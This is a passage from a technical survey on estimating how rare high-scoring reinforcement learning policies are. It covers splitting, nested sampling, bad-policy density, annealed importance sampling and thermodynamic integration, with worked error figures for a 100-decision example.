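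The exponential distribution is memoryless, so a particle's remaining distance above any level it has passed is again exponential with mean 1. The distance from the current level to the worst of N such particles is then exponential with mean 1/N. Each step raises the level by an independent distance of this kind, and the level must rise by −ln p in total, where p is the true probability of a strong policy. The number of steps J therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p.

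The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. So J/N is an unbiased estimate of −ln p with variance −ln p/N, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits:

estimated log-rarity = J/(N ln 2), with standard error √(L/(N ln 2)),

where L is the true log-rarity. This removes the bias that usually comes from taking the logarithm of an estimated probability. For the 100 decisions with 1,000 particles, J averages about 38,700 with a standard deviation of 197, and the estimated log-rarity is 55.9 bits with a standard error of 0.28.

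Ties cause larger errors here than in the version that keeps a tenth. Suppose all 1,000 particles have at least 89 decisions right, and about 880 of them have exactly 89. A program that replaced these 880 one at a time with policies scoring 90 or more, and multiplied its estimate by 0.999 each time, would get a factor of 0.41 for this stage. The true factor is 0.12, so the program would underestimate the rarity by 1.8 bits for one point of score. Breaking ties at random prevents this error, as does replacing all the tied particles together and multiplying by the fraction that survived.

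### Nested sampling

Nested sampling, which John Skilling developed in the 2000s for Bayesian statistics, is the same procedure described in terms of a shrinking volume. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2018) lists it with subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting as techniques that appeared in different fields under different names.

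Each time the program discards the worst of N particles, the volume of policies above the current level shrinks by a random factor whose logarithm averages −1/N. After i steps, the volume is therefore close to e^(−i/N), whatever the task. Recording each discarded particle's score with this volume gives an estimate of log-rarity at every threshold. With 1,000 particles, each bit of rarity takes about 693 steps. In the 100-decision task, the level would pass 60 after about 3,600 steps and 80 after about 21,300.

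In Skilling's application, a particle is a setting of a statistical model's parameters, and its score is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under those parameters. The aim is to find the average likelihood over the reference distribution, which nested sampling approximates by multiplying each recorded likelihood by the volume lost at that step and adding the results.

### Errors under ideal conditions

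The error formula for several levels follows from the one for direct sampling. A stage that keeps a share p₀ of N independent particles has a squared relative error of (1−p₀)/(N p₀). If the errors at the m stages are small and independent, their squares add up:

squared relative error ≈ m(1−p₀)/(N p₀).

Replacing only the worst particle makes p₀ equal to 1 − 1/N and m about −N ln p, and the sum comes to about −ln p/N, in agreement with the Poisson calculation. Dividing a small relative error by ln 2, or about 0.69, converts it to bits. For the 100 decisions with N = 1,000 and a continuous score, the formulas give these results:

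| Share kept at each stage | Stages | Policies drawn | Relative error | Error in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 15,400 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 56 | 28,500 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 99.9% (replace only the worst) | 38,700 | 39,700 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The third column counts the first 1,000 policies and every replacement. Replacing only the worst particle is the most accurate but also draws the most policies. If the 10% version had enough particles to also draw 39,700 policies, its error would fall to 0.35 bits, so most of the difference in accuracy comes from drawing more policies.

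Zuev and colleagues recommend keeping between 10% and 30% of the samples at each stage and calculate an optimum of about 20%. Bréhier and colleagues find that replacing one particle at a time is best. The recommendations differ mainly because Zuev and colleagues count N samples as work at every level, including the survivors, which penalizes having many levels, while Bréhier and colleagues count only new draws. In either case, the choice matters little as long as the share is not extreme. By Zuev and colleagues' formula, keeping 10% instead of 20% raises the error by only 5% for the same number of samples, while keeping 1% raises it by 74%. Larger batches also suit parallel computers, because one run of the worst-particle version consists of thousands of sequential steps. With many processors, one can run several copies of it and average their results.

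To reach a relative error ε, the worst-particle version needs about ((ln p)² − ln p)/ε² draws. For a threshold of 90 and an error of 10%, that is about 154,000 draws, compared with 6.5 × 10¹⁸ for direct sampling. The number of draws grows with the square of the log-rarity, whereas in direct sampling it doubles with every bit. Under ideal conditions, about 1,400 particles and a million draws would measure a log-rarity of 1,000 bits with a standard error of one bit.

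### Why the estimates are skewed

The estimate is a product of many factors, each with its own small error, so the error in its logarithm is a sum of many small errors. Such sums tend towards a bell curve, which makes the estimated probability close to log-normal. Its errors are roughly symmetric when measured in bits but lopsided when measured in probability. Working with the logarithm, Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela prove for the idealized case that, for any fixed number of particles replaced per step, the error in the logarithm approaches a bell curve with variance −ln p/N as N grows.

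With 1,000 particles the skew hardly matters. About 95% of runs on the 100 decisions would give a log-rarity between 55.3 and 56.4 bits, or a probability within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. With only 10 particles, a typical run would give about an eighth of the true probability, and occasional large overestimates would bring the average up to the right value. Bréhier and colleagues prove that in the idealized case this average is exactly right for any number of particles and any number replaced per step, but an unbiased estimate can still be too low in most runs. It is usually better to report the result and its error in bits.

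### What correlated particles cost

All these figures assume a continuous score and a fresh, independent sample above every level. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples are not fully independent, because copies of the same survivor stay similar for a while. Bréhier and colleagues call the assumption of exact sampling a severe limitation in practice, but expect the qualitative conclusions to hold without it. Cérou and Guyader split the variance into a part that depends only on the levels and a part that depends on how well the moves mix. The first part is the minimum variance, which a real run reaches only if a particle's position after its moves is independent of where it started.

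Zuev and colleagues account for correlation by multiplying the squared error by a factor 1 + γ, so N correlated particles give the same accuracy as N/(1+γ) independent ones. In one of their tests, the true probability was 0.001, the space had 1,000 dimensions, and subset simulation used three levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1 and 1,000 particles. The formula for independent particles gives a relative error of 0.16, but the actual relative error over 50 runs was 0.28, so each thousand particles gave the accuracy of only about 340 independent ones. In a second test, which simulated a six-storey steel frame in an earthquake, the actual error with 1,000 particles was 0.20, compared with 0.13 from the formula for independent particles.

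If correlation inflated the error on the 100 decisions as much as in the first test, the 10% version would have a standard error of about one bit instead of 0.56, which is still very good for a log-rarity of 55.9. But both tests are fairly benign. The error is much larger if the particles miss a whole cluster of strong policies, or if a level lets through such a small fraction that no particles survive.

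### Bad-policy density

Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021) arrived at the same counting problem in *Bad-Policy Density* while looking for a measure of how hard a reinforcement learning task is to learn. Some earlier measures capture only one kind of difficulty. One, based on how much the value of the next state varies, is zero for every task without randomness, however hard the task is.

Their setting is a finite Markov decision process (MDP), a task with a limited number of states and actions in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A deterministic stationary policy assigns one action to each state. The bad-policy density is the fraction of these policies whose expected return from the starting state is at most τ:

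BPD_τ(M) = (number of policies π with V^π(s₀) ≤ τ) / (number of all policies),

where M is the MDP, s₀ is the starting state and V^π(s₀) is the expected return of policy π from there, usually with later rewards discounted. The remaining policies are the strong ones. With a uniform reference distribution, the log-rarity is therefore −log₂(1 − BPD), apart from the treatment of policies that score exactly τ. Abel and colleagues themselves suspect that a logarithm of the density will be more informative for tasks of practical interest, because nearly all policies in such tasks are bad.

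Abel and colleagues illustrate the measure with the N-chain, a row of N states in which the agent starts at the left end and can go left or right. Going right in the last state gives a reward of 1 each time. In the other states, the hard version gives −0.2 for going right and 0.05 for going left, so the action with the higher immediate reward leads away from the goal. The easy version gives 0.5 for going left and 0 for going right. They computed the value of every policy, discounting future rewards by 5% per step. As τ rises, the density of bad policies jumps in the hard version and climbs much more gradually in the easy one.

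A chain of ten states, which has 1,024 policies, shows why. Half of the policies go left in the first state and stay there, which scores 1 in the hard version and 10 in the easy version. Only one policy goes right in all ten states, and it scores about 11 in the hard version and 12.6 in the easy one. For a threshold of 9, the log-rarity is therefore 10 bits in the hard version and about 1 bit in the easy version.

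The measure has some of the same weaknesses as log-rarity. It depends on τ, so Abel and colleagues suggest plotting it for all τ. It also doesn't account for how rewards guide learning. Two versions of a task can have the same density of bad policies even though one is much easier for a learning algorithm because it offers helpful intermediate rewards.

### Exact counting is hard

Policies that act optimally in every state are easy to count by multiplying together the number of optimal actions in each state. Lowering the standard slightly makes the problem much harder. Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether the bad-policy density equals a given number is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for it would therefore yield efficient algorithms for every problem in the class NP, including many for which none is known.

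The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers on a list add up to a target. The task has one state for each number, where one action gives a reward equal to that number and the other gives no reward. The agent starts in one of these states at random, and the task ends after a single action. A policy therefore selects a subset of the numbers, and its expected return is the subset's sum divided by the length of the list.

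For example, the numbers 3, 5 and 8 have eight subsets. If the target is 8, three subsets sum to less than the target and five sum to the target or less, so the density of bad policies jumps from 3/8 to 5/8 as the threshold passes the value that corresponds to 8. The jump means that at least one subset sums to 8, and in this case both {8} and {3, 5} do. Anyone who could compute the density quickly could detect such jumps, and so solve subset-sum quickly.

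Computing the density is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. These results concern exact answers in the worst case and do not rule out good approximations. Sampling policies at random easily gives an additive approximation, which is within a fixed distance ε of the true fraction, but this is uninformative when strong policies are rare. If one policy in 10¹⁷ is strong, an estimate of zero is off by only 10⁻¹⁷.

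Abel and colleagues used this method with 500 random policies per setting on a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal and avoid a lava pit. The true density must rise steadily with τ, but the estimates did not because of sampling error.

### A chain over states instead of thresholds

To estimate log-rarity, we need a multiplicative approximation, which is an estimate within a given percentage of the true fraction of strong policies. Abel and colleagues propose computing one with a chain of conditional probabilities, as in splitting, but they keep the score threshold fixed and change the number of states the agent controls at each step.

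The method puts the states in a fixed order. At stage i, the agent follows its own policy in the first i states and takes the best available action in the rest. Let T_i be the set of policies that reach the threshold this way. At stage 0 the agent takes the best available action in every state, so T₀ contains every policy, provided that the threshold is achievable. At the last stage the agent follows its own policy in every state, so the set contains exactly the strong policies. Replacing a best action with the policy's own choice never improves the score, so each set contains the next. The fraction of strong policies is therefore the product, over all stages, of the share of each set that remains in the next.

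With two actions per state, at least half of the policies survive each stage. Each policy in T_i has a partner that differs from it only in state i+1. Both are in T_i because the agent did not yet control that state. One of the two takes the action that the optimal help would have taken there, so it still reaches the threshold and survives when the agent takes over the state. Levels based on scores have no such guarantee, and a small rise in the threshold can eliminate nearly every particle.

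In the 100-decision example, the agent makes the first i decisions at stage i, and the rest are filled in correctly. The first ten stages eliminate no samples, because ten mistakes are allowed. After that, the surviving share falls gradually to 0.555 at the last stage, and the product of all 100 shares is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. With 1,000 independent samples at each stage, the relative error would be at most about 0.32, or less than half a bit.

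To estimate each share, one draws policies uniformly from T_i and counts how many are also in T_{i+1}. (The published proof reverses the two sets in this step.) The theorem assumes that these uniform samples can be drawn. Abel and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that an efficient method exists, by analogy with Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair's 1989 method for approximately counting the matchings in a graph. A Markov chain that changes one action at a time could supply approximate samples if it mixes quickly inside every T_i.

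The chain over states also requires the best possible actions in every state that the agent does not yet control. Standard planning algorithms can compute these for a small MDP with known rules. For chess, or for a robot that must learn by trial and error, computing them would mean solving the task first. Splitting by score requires only a way to score each policy and a way to change it slightly.

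## Annealed importance sampling and thermodynamic integration

Annealing has the same requirements as splitting by score. It applies a preference for high scores and strengthens that preference in small steps, rather than discarding every policy below a threshold. Annealed importance sampling and thermodynamic integration both use these steps to estimate a normalizing constant, Z(β). Getting a log-rarity from Z(β) takes one more calculation, because Z(β) is not the fraction of strong policies.

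### Tilting the reference distribution

The tilted distribution reweights the reference distribution P by an exponential function of the score. It gives a policy π the probability

P_β(π) = P(π) exp(β × score(π)) / Z(β).

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the tilted distribution favors high scores. At β = 0, the tilted distribution is the reference distribution. For a given β, each additional point of score multiplies a policy's probability relative to the reference distribution by e^β. Dividing by Z(β), the average of exp(β × score) under the reference distribution, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

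For the 100 yes/no decisions, the exponential splits into one factor per decision, so the decisions stay independent. Each decision is right with probability e^β/(1+e^β), and Z(β) = ((1+e^β)/2)¹⁰⁰. At β = ln 9 ≈ 2.197, that probability is 0.9 and the mean score is 90. The distribution is then the same as the 0.9 source described earlier, in which 58% of policies are strong.

A hard threshold of 90 treats scores of 90 and 100 alike and excludes a score of 89. Under the tilt at ln 9, a policy with 89 right answers is one ninth as probable as an otherwise similar one with 90. A Metropolis walk accepts the loss of a point with probability 1/9, so it can pass through slightly weaker policies on its way to better ones. Tilting has the disadvantage that it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Squaring every score leaves all log-rarities unchanged but produces a different sequence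 of tilted distributions, which may be easier or harder to sample.

Z(β) must also be finite. *A unified perspective on exponential tilt and bridge algorithms for rare trajectories* (2023) restricts exponential tilting to light-tailed distributions, in which extreme values become rare fast enough. Any task with a maximum score meets this condition.

### Annealed importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates an average over one distribution by drawing from another and weighting the draws. The simplest way to estimate Z(β) is to draw policies from the reference distribution and average exp(β × score). For the 100 decisions at β = ln 9, the true average is 5¹⁰⁰, or about 7.9 × 10⁶⁹. Nearly all of it comes from policies that score around 90, which random draws almost never produce. Reducing the error to 10% would need about 3 × 10²³ draws, more than counting strong policies directly would.

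Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, divided this correction into many small ones. The physicist Christopher Jarzynski independently developed essentially the same method for calculating free energies, which are minus the logarithms of normalizing constants. With inverse temperatures 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_n, one run works like this:

1. Draw a policy from the reference distribution and give it a weight of 1.
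2. Raise the inverse temperature from β_{k−1} to β_k, and multiply the weight by exp((β_k − β_{k−1}) × score), using the current policy's score.
3. Change the policy by Markov chain Monte Carlo moves that leave the tilted distribution at β_k unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the inverse temperature reaches β_n.

If π_{k−1} is the policy just before the k-th rise in temperature, the final weight is

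w = exp[ Σ (β_k − β_{k−1}) × score(π_{k−1}) ],

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n. The average weight over many independent runs estimates Z(β_n).

This estimate is unbiased even if there are too few moves to reach the tilted distribution. The proof tracks the average of weight × f over all possible runs, where f is any function of the policy. At the start, this is the average of f under the reference distribution. After the first reweighting, it is the reference average of exp(β₁ × score) × f, which equals Z(β₁) times the mean of f under the tilted distribution at β₁. The moves do not change this average because they leave that tilted distribution unchanged. The same argument applies at every later temperature, and setting f = 1 at the end shows that the average weight is Z(β_n).

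An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. If the moves did nothing, the run would reduce to single-step importance sampling, which is also unbiased but needs 3 × 10²³ draws.

The logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, because the logarithm of an average is always at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Grosse, Maddison and Salakhutdinov, in *Annealing Between Distributions by Averaging Moments*, calculate the shortfall for a single run. They assume perfect transitions, meaning that each set of moves produces a fresh, independent draw from the current tilted distribution. Then

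average of ln w = ln Z(β_n) − Σ KL(P_{β_{k−1}} ‖ P_{β_k}).

Every temperature step therefore costs the KL divergence between neighbouring distributions. Halving the size of a small step divides its KL divergence by about four and doubles the number of steps, so the total falls in proportion to 1/n. For the 100 decisions with evenly spaced temperatures up to ln 9, perfect transitions give these results:

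| Temperature steps | Average shortfall of log₂ w, in bits | Runs for 10% error in Z | Policies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.7 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 6.4 | 441,000 | 4.4 million |
| 88 | 0.7 | 170 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 9 | 9,200 |

Averaging the weights of many runs before taking the logarithm reduces the shortfall further. The remaining shortfall makes policies look rarer than they are, because a lower Z(β) gives a higher log-rarity. Runs in the opposite direction, from exact samples of the final distribution down to β = 0, have the opposite bias, so using both kinds of run can bracket the true value.

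The row with 88 steps follows Neal's rule. With perfect transitions and many steps, ln w is roughly normally distributed with variance σ₀²/n, where σ₀² is a constant, and unequal weights divide the effective number of samples by exp(σ₀²/n). Getting a weighted sample from the final distribution therefore takes the least computation when n = σ₀², which makes the variance of ln w equal to 1. Here σ₀² is about 88. For estimating Z alone, more steps still help a little, and the total number of policies falls towards 8,800.

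Neal also found that the best number of annealing steps grows in proportion to the number of independent components in a problem, while the computation needed for single-step importance sampling grows exponentially.

Real moves are not perfect, so extra computing time can go to more moves at each temperature or to more temperatures. Neal compared the two on a six-dimensional bell curve, with 1,000 runs through 200 distributions. The estimated normalizing constant was 0.000236 with a standard error of 0.000008, compatible with the true value of 0.000248. The weights, scaled to average 1, had a variance of 1.12. Halving the moves at each temperature raised the variance to 2.18, and halving the number of temperatures raised it to 2.72, so for the same computing time it was better to use more temperatures with fewer moves at each.

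### Thermodynamic integration

Thermodynamic integration, which John Kirkwood introduced in physics in 1935, gets the same constant from mean scores. Differentiating ln Z(β) gives

d ln Z(β)/dβ = (1/Z(β)) × average of [score × exp(β × score)] = mean score at β,

where the average in the middle is over the reference distribution. Dividing by Z(β) turns it into an average over the tilted distribution. Since Z(0) = 1, ln Z(0) is zero, and integrating gives

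ln Z(β) = ∫₀^β (mean score at b) db.

So ln Z(β) is the area under the curve of mean score against inverse temperature. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) gives the same derivation for Bayesian statistics, where the log-likelihood replaces the score and the area up to β = 1 is the log probability of the data.

In practice, one runs a Markov chain at several temperatures, averages the scores at each, and adds up the area numerically. With five evenly spaced temperatures from 0 to ln 9, the exact mean scores for the 100 decisions are as follows:

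| β | Mean score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.549 | 63.4 |
| 1.099 | 75 |
| 1.648 | 83.9 |
| 2.197 | 90 |

The true area is 100 ln 5, or 160.9. The trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines, gives 160.5. The shortfall of 0.4 would raise the log-rarity by 0.6 bits.

The slope of the curve at each β is the variance of the score there, so the mean score never falls as β rises. If the mean scores are exact, using the mean at the left end of each interval gives a lower bound on the area, 149.6, and using the mean at the right end gives an upper bound, 171.5. The lower bound is also the average log weight of annealed importance sampling with four steps and perfect transitions, because each step multiplies the weight by a factor computed from a score sampled at the left end of its interval.

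### Choosing the temperatures

*Adaptive Model-Switch Thermodynamic Integration* (2026) separates two sources of error. Discretization error comes from measuring the curve at only a few temperatures, and sampling error comes from averaging a limited number of scores at each. With 1,000 independent policies at each of the five temperatures, the sampling error for the 100 decisions is about 0.2 bits and the discretization error is 0.6 bits, so drawing more policies at the same temperatures would not help much. Using eleven temperatures reduces the discretization error to about 0.09 bits.

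In thermodynamic integration, correlated samples increase the sampling error, and moving to the next temperature before the chain has settled can bias the mean scores. The weights in annealed importance sampling keep the estimate of Z unbiased even when the chain has not settled. Thermodynamic integration has no such correction, so each chain has to run long enough to mix.

For the trapezoidal rule, the discretization error of an interval is half the difference between the forward and reverse KL divergences of the distributions at its two ends. Temperatures should be closest together where the distribution changes fastest. In Bayesian problems this is often near β = 0, where parameters drawn at random fit the data very badly and even a slight tilt removes the worst of them. *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence* (2012) cites a schedule by Nial Friel and Anthony Pettitt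 that performs well in such problems. The schedule uses the temperatures (i/n)⁵ for i from 0 to n, so half of them are below about 0.03. The paper also proposes choosing temperatures during the computation by adding new ones in the interval that contributes most to the estimated error.

Grosse and colleagues derive a simple rule for allocating temperatures in annealed importance sampling with perfect transitions. The rule divides the range of β into segments and gives each a number of temperatures proportional to the square root of (increase in β × increase in mean score). For the 100 decisions, even spacing is close to ideal because the variance of the score falls only from 25 to 9 over the range. The best possible schedule would reduce the average shortfall of ln w by just 2%. The schedule matters much more when the mean score jumps within a narrow range of β, as it does at a phase transition.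 A coarse grid can miss or misplace such a jump.

### Other paths

Raising β gradually is an example of the geometric path. This path goes from a density f_a to a density f_b through densities proportional to f_a^(1−t) × f_b^t, with t rising from 0 to 1. It is the usual choice because it requires only the two densities, which need not be normalized.

Grosse and colleagues proposed averaging moments instead. For a bell curve, these are the means and the average squares and products of the coordinates. If the two bell curves are far apart, the moment path stretches the intermediate distributions along the line between them, so neighbours overlap more. In a test with two elongated bell curves centred 20 units apart and 25 intermediate distributions, the estimate of ln Z was within one nat of the true value on the moment path but was off by 27 nats on the geometric path.

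They also tested restricted Boltzmann machines, simple neural networks that assign probabilities to images, in versions small enough to calculate Z exactly. With 100,000 intermediate distributions, the estimates from both paths came within 0.15 nats of the true value. For one network, 5,000 runs gave the equivalent of 2,686 independent samples on an approximate moment path and 248 on the geometric path. For another, evenly spaced distributions gave the equivalent of 289 on the moment path and 204 on the geometric path, and a tuned schedule raised the moment path's figure to 934.

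If the score is the only quantity averaged, moment averaging still makes every intermediate distribution a tilt of the reference by the score, and changes only the spacing, from equal steps in β to equal steps in mean score. Getting different intermediate distributions would require averaging other features of the policy too, such as the mean size of its weights, and estimating those features among high-scoring policies.

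A neural network can also learn a path from samples of both end distributions. *Entropy Estimates from Stochastic Interpolants* (Rauscher, 2026) uses this approach to measure differences in entropy. If the reference distribution is uniform, log-rarity is the entropy lost by keeping only the strong policies. For a cluster of 13 atoms, one version of the method gave an entropy difference of −34.14 ± 0.11 nats, compared with −34.17 ± 0.02 from thermodynamic integration. However, training requires many samples from the target, and obtaining many varied strong policies is most of the work of estimating their rarity.

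### From Z(β) to the fraction of strong policies

It is easy to mistake Z(β) for a probability. At β = ln 9 it is 7.9 × 10⁶⁹, which obviously isn't one, but replacing the score with minus the regret hides the problem. The average of exp(−β × regret) always lies between 0 and 1. For the 100 decisions at ln 9 it is (5/9)¹⁰⁰, which looks like a log-rarity of 84.8 bits. No threshold has this log-rarity by definition: a perfect policy counts as 1 in the average, a policy with one mistake as 1/9, and one with two mistakes as 1/81. As β goes to infinity, the average approaches the fraction of perfect policies. (For continuous weights that fraction is usually zero, and β times the mean regret typically approaches a constant, the learning coefficient, which describes how volume shrinks near the best policies.)

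Z(β) does give an upper bound on the fraction of strong policies. For β > 0, the quantity exp(β × (score − s)) is at least 1 for every policy that reaches the threshold s, and it is positive for all the others. Its average under the reference distribution is therefore at least the fraction of strong policies:

P(score ≥ s) ≤ e^(−βs) Z(β).

This is the Chernoff bound. Taking logarithms turns it into a lower bound on log-rarity:

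log-rarity(s) ≥ (βs − ln Z(β)) / ln 2.

Every positive β gives a valid bound, and the best is the one at which the mean score equals s. *Analysis and Simulation of Extremes and Rare Events in Complex Systems* (2020) likewise notes that each threshold has its own optimal tilt. For a threshold of 90, β = 1 gives 40.4 bits and β = 3 gives 49.7. At β = ln 9 the calculation is

(90 × 2.197 − 160.9) / 0.693 = 53.1 bits.

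This is also the KL divergence of the 0.9 source from fair coins. The exact log-rarity is 55.9 bits, so the bound is nearly seven times the true probability.

Reweighting tilted samples removes the gap. Solving the definition of the tilted distribution for P(π) and adding up over the strong policies gives

P(score ≥ s) = e^(−βs) Z(β) × A,

where A is the average of exp(−β × (score − s)) under the tilted distribution, with every policy below the threshold counted as zero. A policy exactly at the threshold counts as 1. At β = ln 9, a policy one point above counts as 1/9, because the tilt made it nine times as common relative to one at the threshold.

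For the 100 decisions, A is 0.148, which adds 2.8 bits to the bound and gives the exact value of 55.9 bits. Of the 2.8 bits, 0.8 come from the 42% of tilted policies that miss the threshold, and the other 2.0 come from correcting for the strong policies, which often score well above 90. The gap between the bound and the exact value grows slowly in larger problems of this kind. With 1,000 decisions and a threshold of 900, the bound is 531 bits and the gap is about 4.4 bits.

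The correction needs few samples once Z(β) is known. With independent draws from the tilted distribution at β = ln 9, about 510 policies are enough to estimate the fraction of strong policies to within 10%, compared with 6.5 × 10¹⁸ fair-coin draws. In most tasks Z(β) must itself be estimated, and its error carries over to the estimated fraction. The Chernoff bound is then no longer guaranteed to hold. If the estimate of ln Z is one nat too low, the lower bound on rarity is 1.4 bits too high.

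The same method works for a single score. Harris and Kolmogorov (2020), in *Parameter estimation for Gibbs distributions*, use the identity

P(score = x) = e^(−βx) Z(β) × P_β(score = x).

At β = ln 9, 13.2% of the tilted policies score exactly 90, so the fraction of random policies that score 90 is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Harris and Kolmogorov show that a good β for a given score x leaves a substantial share of the tilted distribution on each side of x, and they find it by binary search. Some scores stay rare at every β. If a score's probability never exceeds one in a million, it takes on the order of a million samples even to tell whether any policy has that score.

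### Using every temperature at once

An annealing run also produces policies at all the lower temperatures, and these contain information about the threshold too. Shirts and Chodera (2008), in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*, give a way to pool them, called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR). Suppose there are N_k independent policies from inverse temperature β_k, and write Z_k for Z(β_k). MBAR gives each policy, whichever temperature it came from, the weight

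v = 1 / Σ_k [N_k exp(β_k × score) / Z_k].

The denominator measures how much the pooled sample over-represents policies with that score. The sum of the weights of all the strong policies estimates their fraction under the reference distribution, and the same weights work for any other threshold.

The unknown constants are estimated from the same data. Each Z_k must equal the sum of v × exp(β_k × score) over all the sampled policies, with Z(0) fixed at 1. A computer can start from a guess and update the constants until they satisfy the equations. Shirts and Chodera also provide formulas for the uncertainty of the estimates. They report that, for independent samples in the large-sample limit, MBAR has the lowest variance of any known estimator that uses such data.

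They demonstrated it on a DNA hairpin, a strand folded back on itself, with 50,000 measurements of its extension at each of 16 pulling forces. For extensions that one force rarely produced, pooling the data from all 16 forces made the error bars more than ten times smaller than using the data from that force alone.

### How the cost grows

Annealing can need far fewer policies than splitting under ideal conditions. These are that every draw is independent, the estimate of Z combines separate averages from many closely spaced temperatures, and extra draws at β = ln 9 are used to estimate the correction A. For the 100 decisions, annealing then needs about 13,500 policies to estimate the fraction of strong policies to within 10%, while splitting that replaces the worst particle at each step needs about 154,000. The advantage grows with the number of decisions, because the draws needed increase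 in proportion to that number for annealing and to its square for splitting. The advantage depends on the mean score rising smoothly with β.

Chehab, Hyvärinen and Risteski (2023), in *Provable benefits of annealing for estimating normalizing constants*, prove a more general version of the benefit for exponential families, in which the logarithm of the density is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant. Tilted distributions have this form, with the score as the only feature and β as its weight. Let d be the distance between the weights of the starting and final distributions. With a single step, even an efficient estimator that uses samples from both ends has a squared error in ln Z that grows at least exponentially in d². On the geometric path with very many intermediate distributions, the squared error is at most

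L²d² / (MN),

where N is the total number of samples, and M and L are lower and upper limits on the variance of the features. For the 100 decisions, M is 9, L is 25 and d is ln 9, so the bound is about 335/N. The actual error is about 88/N. The proof assumes perfect sampling at every temperature and a large N.

Chehab and colleagues also analyse the arithmetic path, which mixes the two unnormalized densities in changing proportions. Its error is again exponential in d² when the ends are far apart, because the first step can cover nearly the whole distance. In the example of 100 decisions, if the final density totals 7.9 × 10⁶⁹, giving it even 1% of the mixture makes the result almost entirely the final distribution. Setting the proportions correctly requires knowing Z, so they first estimate it with the geometric path. In their tests on bell curves, this two-stage method came close to the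 smallest possible error. It still needs samples from mixtures that include the final distribution, so it does not make strong policies easier to reach.

For finite policy spaces, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Simulated Annealing for Partition Function Estimation*, proved in September that a schedule fixed in advance can be as efficient as one that adapts to the samples. To estimate the ratio of Z at two temperatures within relative error ε, their algorithm needs on the order of

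q × ln h / ε²

samples, where q is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio and h an upper limit on the mean score at the higher β. The earliest fixed schedules needed q² in place of q, and a later one needed (ln h)² in place of ln h. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the new rate by more than a constant factor when ln h is at most q and both are large. Using samples from the higher β alone, in a single step, can take on the order of e^q/ε². Doubling q therefore doubles the cost of annealing but squares that factor of the single-step cost.

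The theorem assumes exact samples, or sufficiently close approximations, and scores that are either 0 or at least 1. For the 100 decisions, its schedule has about 195 temperatures, and guaranteeing an error of at most 10% with probability at least 3/4 takes about six million samples. The annealing figures above are much smaller because they use the known variance of this one task, whereas the theorem covers every task with the same q and h.

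These results leave out the cost of the Markov chain moves. Guo, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, include it for policies with continuous parameters and moves that follow the gradient with added noise. For a problem with D parameters, the dominant part of their bound, up to logarithmic factors, is

D × S² × 𝒜² / ε⁴

gradient evaluations. S limits how fast the gradient of the log density can change. The action 𝒜 measures how far and how fast probability has to move along the path. The proof does not require the final distribution to have a single peak, but the action can be enormous when it has several. For an equal mixture of two bell curves a distance m apart, with their version of the geometric path starting around one of the two, the action grows at least as fast as e^(m²/40).

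Annealing does better when both peaks keep a substantial share of the probability throughout. Agarwal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Langevin AIS for multimodal distributions*, study a landscape with two basins of equal or nearly equal depth. For a fixed accuracy, the running time of annealed importance sampling grows with the square of the inverse temperature, while that of a chain run only at the final temperature grows exponentially. The annealed runs settle into the two basins in reasonable proportions while crossing between them is still easy, and the weights correct the remaining imbalance. The result requires a smooth landscape and ignores the error from simulating the moves in discrete steps. Its constants also depend on the number of dimensions in a way the proof does not make explicit, so the result gives no usable running time for a large neural network.

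Many practical programs add resampling: after each rise in β, they copy particles with large weights and drop those with small ones. This method, sequential Monte Carlo, is splitting with soft weights in place of thresholds. Resampling keeps a few heavy particles from dominating the estimate, but makes the particles depend on one another, which complicates the theory. According to *On the complexity of standard and waste-free SMC samplers* (2026), the weights are typically heavy-tailed, and guarantees designed for ordinary averages do not give sharp rates for the normalizing constant. Existing bounds on the computation needed for error ε typically grow between 1/ε³ and 1/ε⁴, so halving the error would multiply the bound by 8 to 16, compared with 4 for independent draws.

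## Moves, noisy scores and sparse rewards in policy space

Splitting and annealing require moves between policies and a score for each policy. Both are easy to supply for the 100 yes/no decisions, where a move flips one decision and the score is an exact count. Most reinforcement learning tasks are harder because a policy may be a network with thousands of weights, its score depends partly on luck, and on some tasks nearly every policy scores zero.

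### Moves for tables and networks

A move must leave the reference distribution unchanged, so a chain that accepted every move would keep producing ordinary random policies. If a policy is a table with an independently drawn action for each state, the simplest move picks a state at random and redraws its action.

The obvious move for a network, adding random noise to every weight, fails in large spaces for a reason that Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015) explain in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation*. If the reference distribution draws each of n weights from a standard normal distribution, the squares of the weights add up to about n. Adding standard normal noise roughly doubles that sum, which lowers the probability density by a factor of about e^(n/2). With 1,000 weights the factor is about e⁵⁰⁰, so the Metropolis rule rejects practically every proposal.

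The remedy is to shrink the weights slightly before adding the noise:

w′ = √(1 − a²) × w + a × ξ,

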